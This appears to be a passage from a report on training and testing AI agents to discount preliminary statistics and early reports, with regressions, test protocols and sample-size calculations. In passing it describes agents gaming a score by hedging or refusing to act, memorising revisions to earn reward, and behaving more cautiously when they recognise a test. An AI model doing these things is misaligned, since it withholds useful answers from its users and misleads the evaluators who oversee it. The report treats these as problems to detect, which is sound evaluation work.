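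The agent that always discounts got the best belief score in the table despite using the wrong method, because BEA happened to revise growth upward, toward the agent's prior. If revisions are pure news, this agent will score 0.11 lower on average than the one that uses the record, but the difference between them in a single episode has a standard deviation of about 0.48. The average difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 70 similar episodes. GDP provides four episodes a year, so collecting that many for one country would take more than 17 years.

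Training on real outcomes alone could therefore reward discounting series that should get full weight. A developer could start with thousands of artificial series in which the correct weight is known, using a Bayesian teacher to give the exact answer for each. The developer could then train the agent on real archives covering many statistics and countries. British, Italian and Japanese GDP would be useful alongside American GDP, since Faust, Rogers and Wright found their revisions much more predictable than American ones.

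An agent could also learn to react to the word "preliminary" and ignore each series' record. Suppose the best weight is 0.69 for half the series and 1 for the other half, and that first releases vary equally in both. An agent that reads only the label would do best with a weight of about 0.85 for everything. If the revisions have a variance of 1, its average squared error would be only 8 to 11 percent higher than that of an agent that reads the record, so it would have only a weak incentive to learn to read the record.

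If the weights were 0.2 and 1 instead, the extra squared error would be nearly seven times as large. The training set should therefore contain extreme cases, including "preliminary" figures that agencies almost never change and unlabelled ones that they change a lot. The software could also pair the same figure and label with two different records, so that only the record explains why the right answers differ.

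Hindsight is harder to remove. A model that has already read about a revision can score well by remembering it, and the reward would then strengthen the look-ahead bias seen in the date tests. An agent with live web search could look up the September figure. The software should give it only pages from before the chosen date and, wherever possible, use periods after the model's training data ends. Such periods are scarce, since a year adds only 12 payroll reports, so artificial series are needed here as well.

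The choice of training episodes can also leak information about revisions. If a developer picks dates because they had famous revisions, the agent will learn to expect a large revision in every task. Meng and colleagues avoid a similar problem by selecting the alternative to a step using only what the agent had seen before that step. They prove that choosing the alternative after looking at the agent's own choice can bias training enough to make a bad decision look good.

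The belief score discourages hedging, because doubling a correct standard deviation lowers the score by an average of 0.32 points per episode. Halving it lowers the score by 0.81, so an agent that is unsure of its own uncertainty should lean toward the wider range. But the score covers only the two numbers, so an agent could still hide a precise estimate among four paragraphs of warnings, or refuse to act unless a stated payoff forces it to. The developer would also have to score the written answer, and vary the payoffs so that acting immediately is best in about half the episodes.

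### Prompts and software rules

Training is expensive, and a developer who only uses a commercial model may not be able to do it. Prompting is the cheapest alternative. Ashkinaze's prompts improved source discernment, and a prompt can include the exact standard error and past revisions of the series the agent is using.

A prompt that imposes a fixed rule is riskier. For example, Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to count each source once. In puzzles with independent reports, it raised the average squared error of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol from almost zero to 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of 21 percentage points. An instruction such as "Discount preliminary figures by 30 percent" could similarly worsen an agent's estimates for series whose revisions are news.

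Rules in the agent's software can be more precise. The wholesaler's software could download the right vintage, calculate the weight from the record, and schedule the order for review on 8 January. It could also block irreversible payments until the estimated probability passes the threshold. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to rules, but they accept that rules make sense when errors are so serious that "predictability and evaluability become critical". The current Model Spec allows a user's instructions to override the model's caution about side effects, but a software block would still apply.

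For scheduled statistics with long records, a calculation of this kind is probably better than training because it gives the same answer every time and a person can check it. Training is more useful where no table of past errors exists. In the port case, the software can enforce the 88 percent threshold for the non-refundable booking, but the model still estimates the probability, and it may have counted a copied article as a second independent source.

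## How to test whether an agent discounts correctly

A single episode can't show whether an agent gives early reports the right weight. In the training example, the agent that always discounted got the best belief score by luck. A tester needs many cases and has to check beliefs and actions separately.

The protocol below has four parts. Researchers have tried the main idea behind each, but no published study appears to have run all four on revised statistics or breaking news.

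| Test | What the tester varies | What the tester measures | Already tried on | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | A figure's status and error record | The weight the agent gives it | Coin tosses, blurred images, patient records | First releases and final values of one statistic |
| Coherence | The questions and evidence | Whether the agent's present belief predicts its next change of mind | Forecasting, chemistry experiments | Successive vintages of a statistic |
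| Action | Probability, possible loss, cost of delay | The point at which the agent stops waiting | Puzzles and coding tasks | Actions based on early reports |
| Correction | The report, after the agent has used it | Changes to estimates, notes, actions and messages | Outdated memories | Repaired actions and corrected messages |

### Recovering the weight

For the belief test, the tester writes pairs of cases that differ only in a figure's status and error record. In each case, the agent expects GDP growth of 2.0 percent, the long-run average, and then reads a published figure between −2 and 6 percent.

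In half of the cases the figure is a first release, and the agent also sees a list of earlier first releases with their final values. The tester constructs this list so that regressing the final values on the first releases gives a slope of 0.69. In the other half, the same figure is the final value itself, so the right weight is 1. A separate regression for each half,

agent's estimate = *a* + *k* × published figure

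then gives the weight *k* that the agent actually used. The table shows four possible results, with each agent's estimate after a figure of 0.0 percent.

| Agent | Weight, first release | Weight, final value | Estimate, first release | Estimate, final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts correctly | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Over-trusts first releases | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Over-discounts everything | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
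| Has the right gap but is too cautious | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The agent with weights of 0.95 treats a first release as nearly final. The one with weights of 0.40 ignores most of the evidence even when the figure can no longer change. The last agent's weights for first releases and final values differ by the right amount, 0.31, but both are too low. The tester therefore has to report both weights, not just the difference.

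Li and colleagues recovered weights in a similar way in their coin experiments, but they regressed the model's answer on the old evidence as well as the new. If the two slopes are *A* for the old evidence and *S* for the new, the weight is

*k* = *S* / (*A* + *S*)

This ratio separates how an agent weighs evidence from a habit of giving answers too close to the average. Suppose an agent weighs a first release correctly but then moves each answer halfway to the average. Its slopes will be 0.155 and 0.345 instead of 0.31 and 0.69, but the ratio will still be 0.69. The tester should report the simple slope too, because the owner gets answers too close to the average whatever the cause.

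The tester has to vary the prior to estimate *A*. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with patient records. A model received the same record with five different prior risks, from 10 to 90 percent, in an otherwise identical prompt. The part on mechanical ventilation alone produced 22,900 answers. In the GDP test, the slope on the prior should be 0.31 for first releases and zero for final values.

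A simpler version of the test checks only whether the agent's weight on the evidence moves in the right direction. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) had nine models estimate lengths, positions and distances, then made the evidence worse, for example by blurring the images. A model gained a point if it then relied more on its prior and lost one if it relied on it less. It got no point if the prior's weight rose above 0.9, because it was then almost ignoring the image. This version can't replace the regression, because an agent could get full marks by lowering its weight on the evidence from 0.96 to 0.95.

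An average weight can also hide a large difference between how an agent responds to supporting and opposing information. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as an ideal observer would after advice that opposed its answer, but 1.095 times as much after advice that supported it. The tester should therefore fit separate slopes for figures that support the agent's current plan and figures that oppose it.

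Some cases should also come late in a long task. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B changed its beliefs by about the right amount early in a repeated game and by too little later.

### Predictable changes of mind

The belief test requires a known error record, which breaking news rarely has. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that needs no correct answers. If an agent puts the chance of a terminal fire at 70 percent and expects to put it at 80 percent in an hour, it should put it at 80 percent now. Its estimate may later change a lot, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change from what it believes now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

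The Martingale Score is the slope *M* in a regression over many questions:

next belief − present belief = constant + *M* × present belief

A rational agent has an *M* of zero. If *M* is positive, the agent tends to move further toward whatever it already favoured, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If *M* is negative, its beliefs tend to fall back, as they would after an overreaction. With an *M* of 0.1, an agent at 80 percent will move on average 5 percentage points further upward than an agent at 30 percent.

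This is nearly the same calculation as the noise test for statistical agencies, which regresses the revision on the first release. In the GDP example, the first releases contain noise, and that regression has a slope of 0.69 − 1, or −0.31. Now suppose an agent starts from average growth, gives each first release a weight of *c*, and later accepts the final value in full. Its score is

*M* = 0.69/*c* − 1

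The score is zero if *c* is 0.69. Over-trust makes it negative (−0.27 for the agent that uses 0.95), and over-discounting makes it positive (+0.73 for the agent that uses 0.40).

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, opinions from an online debate forum, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to question their own views made hardly any difference. On the forecasting questions, combinations with scores further from zero tended to be less accurate.

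In that study, the model's own reasoning, rather than a new report, usually came between one belief and the next. The positive scores suggest that models' reasoning moves them further toward a view they already hold, but they are weak evidence of how an agent would treat a statement from the port authority.

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the score to models that did receive new data. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments in tasks such as protein design, saw the results, and chose again. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how strongly they believed that each option, such as a particular solvent, belonged to the best combination.

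All five overreacted to new results. Their beliefs also moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones. A port agent reading a stream of reports is closer to this situation than to He's, so trusting them too much may be its more likely error, although chemistry results are not much like news.

Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the original score. Whoever reads beliefs from a model's text will make random errors, and if one reading is too high, the next change will probably look like a fall. A simulated agent that was perfectly rational therefore scored −0.035. Their correction brings in the belief before the present one:

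corrected *M* = covariance(next change, previous belief) / covariance(present belief, previous belief)

The error in the previous reading doesn't affect the next change, so it no longer biases the result. The simulated agent's corrected score was +0.002. For this correction, the tester needs three successive readings of each belief instead of two. Random reading errors lower the uncorrected score, so they can't explain He's positive scores.

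An agent can pass this test without being accurate. One that ignores every report and never changes its estimates scores exactly zero. Opposite errors can also cancel out. The agent that reads only the label uses a weight of 0.85 where 0.69 or 1 would be right, so it over-trusts half of the figures and over-discounts the rest, but its overall score is close to zero. The tester should therefore calculate the score separately for each type of figure and also measure accuracy.

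### From waiting to acting

In the action test, the tester tells the agent the probability that a report is true, so that a mistaken belief about it can't affect the result. In the port example, the tester would raise this probability in steps from 5 to 99 percent and record how often the agent books space at another port. The agent's switch point is the probability at which it books half the time, and it should equal the waiting threshold from decision theory. The tester then repeats the test with different costs, given here in thousands of dollars.

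| Loss if the report is false | Cost of delay if it is true | Right switch point |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20 | 88% |
| 150 | 150 | 50% |
| 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 10 | 150 | 6% |

An agent that always waited until it was 88 percent sure would look perfect in the first row and far too cautious in the last.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) found a fixed habit of this kind in a small model, Qwen3-8B. The model had to read a data file in an unknown format, and could check the format first, for a penalty, or run its code on a guess. Training raised its average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but that average doesn't show that the trained model still never ran code before checking, whatever the relative penalties.

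In a simpler puzzle, the same model looked for a prize in one of three boxes and could check a box before choosing, though each check made the prize smaller. It followed the reference strategy in 94 percent of games when the prompt gave the probabilities and the model could reason first. This fell to 23 percent without the probabilities and to 20 percent without the reasoning. The port test should also include a version in which the agent has to estimate the probability from the reports. If the agent switches at the right point only when the prompt states the probability, it needs a better way to estimate the probability rather than a new decision rule.

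The answer key also needs checking. Ding and colleagues' rule is to choose a box at once if its probability exceeds the share of the prize left after one check, and otherwise to check the most likely box. With three boxes, this isn't always best. Suppose the probabilities are 50, 25 and 25 percent and each check leaves 60 percent of the prize. Under the rule, the agent would check first, which is worth at most 0.48, but choosing at once is worth 0.50. A tester can avoid such errors by calculating the value of every sequence of choices, starting from the last step.

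Depending on the possible harm, the right decision may be to act on stored information, check it first, or decline without checking. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days ago in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* The agent can send printed documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before it sends something valuable. They prove that if checks are imperfect, the agent should decline without checking once the possible harm exceeds a certain level.

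In a version of the port example, suppose that the report has a 30 percent chance of being false and that giving up the booking costs 20. A check costs 2 and is right 90 percent of the time. The agent should book without checking if booking on a false report would cost less than about 33, and check first if it would cost between 33 and 373. Above 373, it should give up the booking without checking, because an imperfect check no longer removes enough risk to justify its cost.

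An agent that declines everything never does harm, so the tester also has to count how often an agent acts. Wang and colleagues did this when they compared their method with a simpler one that ignored how each check might change the decision. By their measure, neither method approved a harmful action, but theirs approved 44 percent of proposed actions, compared with 39 percent for the simpler one, and spent a third less on checks.

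### After the revision

In the correction test, the tester lets the agent act on a first release and then gives it the revision. Suppose that on 8 January BLS revises the November payroll figure from −6,000 to +40,000. With the earlier illustrative forecast error of 75,000 jobs and the second estimate's standard error of 73,000, the new figure should get a weight of 0.51 against the forecast. The agent's best estimate should therefore rise from 46,000 to about 64,000. An agent that copied the new figure would instead lower its estimate to 40,000, even though the revision was upward. The tester therefore has to calculate the correct estimate, not just check whether the new figure appears in the agent's answer.

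Two agents with the same estimate in December may also react differently in January, because models often weigh a list of evidence differently from a summary of it. Li and colleagues selected cases in which the list and the summary had led to the same estimate. In four of six models, 16 new coin tosses still moved the summary-based estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the list-based one. In a fifth, the list-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far as the summary-based one. The tester should therefore run each correction twice, once with the original report in view and once with only the agent's note about it.

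*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle stored notes, using 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory outdated without mentioning it. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The model then has to respond to a direct question about whether the user still cycles, a request for a bike maintenance plan that assumes the user does, and a request for a commuting plan that mentions neither the bike nor the leg. The best model responded correctly 55.2 percent of the time.

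The wholesaler's tester could likewise ask the agent for the November jobs figure, then ask which orders to cancel "since employers cut 6,000 jobs", and finally ask for a spring order without mentioning jobs. An agent that passed only the first test would report the corrected figure but still act on the old one.

Dates on notes can also mislead an agent. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models an outdated note and the current value from an authoritative source. The largest model never followed a plain outdated note, but it always followed the most misleading version, which looked newer than the current value. In a separate test of dates, a difference of only one day made the larger models rely on the note much more.

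An agent could create this problem for itself. If it summarizes its December reasoning on 10 January, the old −6,000 will appear in a note dated later than BLS's revision. The tester should include such a note and check that the agent goes by when BLS published the figure, not when the note was written.

The revised figure may also affect many later steps. The wholesaler's agent may have used the −6,000 in a sales forecast, the forecast in an order, and the order in an email to a shop. *PACMI* (2026) proposes a memory system that records which memories depend on which, marks the affected ones when new evidence replaces their source, and keeps the old versions as history. Its benchmark uses one new piece of evidence, six memories and a fixed two-step chain. The paper acknowledges that its scores for tracing the effects only confirm that the software works as designed. A test of the wholesaler's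 agent would need longer chains, including orders that the agent has to change or cancel.

None of these studies tests whether an agent corrects what it has told other people. A tester could have the agent send the first release to two colleagues, one of whom is using it to set a budget and the other of whom later gets the revision from someone else. After the revision, the agent should write to the first colleague but doesn't need to write to the second. Some revisions should also be trivial, such as a change from −6,000 to −10,000, because otherwise an agent that sent an alert after every change would get full marks.

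### Threats to validity

Testing needs the same safeguards against hindsight as training. He and colleagues used only questions whose answers became known after the models' training data ended. A test on real revisions should likewise use only first releases published after that date. Most of the belief test has to use invented series.

Unlike the NewsGuard and NPR audits, the test must include early reports that turned out to be true. The tester should keep the usual proportion of true reports or tell the agent the new one. Otherwise, if 85 percent of a site's early reports are normally right but the tester makes half of them false, an agent with well-founded trust in the site will appear too trusting.

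A tester can check whether an agent reacts only to the word "preliminary" by showing it figures with and without the word, pairing each version once with a record of noise revisions and once with a record of news revisions. The right weight is 0.69 with the noise record and 1 with the news record, whether or not the word appears. Labels do influence models. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the "notes" label from outdated information, the four models followed that information 23 to 39 percentage points more often.

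The layout of a prompt can have a similar effect. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction for the next toss did not change when 16 new tosses were added to the end of the old list, but changed too much when the same tosses were on a separate line. The tester should therefore use several layouts and wordings, and change the order of any answer options. The tester should also run each case several times, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

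A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than it does at work. Matched cases partly protect against this, because if the model lowers both of its weights by the same amount, the gap between them will still be right even though the weights are wrong. The tester can make the test harder to recognise by placing each case inside an ordinary task, with real order histories and only one GDP question per session. To estimate the effect of recognition, the tester can tell the model that it is being tested in some runs but not others, and compare the weights. A better check is to have the deployed agent save its estimate before and after every report it reads, and run the same regression on those records.

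### How many cases

The number of cases depends on how much the published figures vary, how much the agent's answers scatter around the regression line, and how small a gap in weights the tester wants to detect. With *n* cases of each type,

standard error of the gap = (scatter of answers / spread of figures) × √(2/*n*)

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, the tester needs a standard error no larger than the gap divided by 2.8. This gives

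*n* = 15.7 × (scatter / spread)² / gap²

Suppose the published figures have a standard deviation of 2 points and the agent's answers scatter around the line by 1 point. To detect the correct gap of 0.31 between first releases and final values, the tester needs 15.7 × 0.25/0.31², or 41 cases of each type. Detecting a gap of 0.1 would require about 390 of each. More extreme figures would reduce these numbers, but an agent may reasonably distrust a report of 15 percent growth, which would change the weight the tester is trying to measure.

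Running the same cases again helps less than adding new ones. If half of the variance in the answers comes from randomness between runs, averaging five runs of each case reduces the number of cases needed from 41 to 25. Even an unlimited number of runs would reduce it only to 21, because the agent also responds differently to different cases.

With 41 cases of each type, the 95 percent margin of error for the measured gap is about ±0.22. A tester who measured a gap of 0.1 could not tell whether the agent treats first releases and final values alike or discounts first releases by nearly the right amount.
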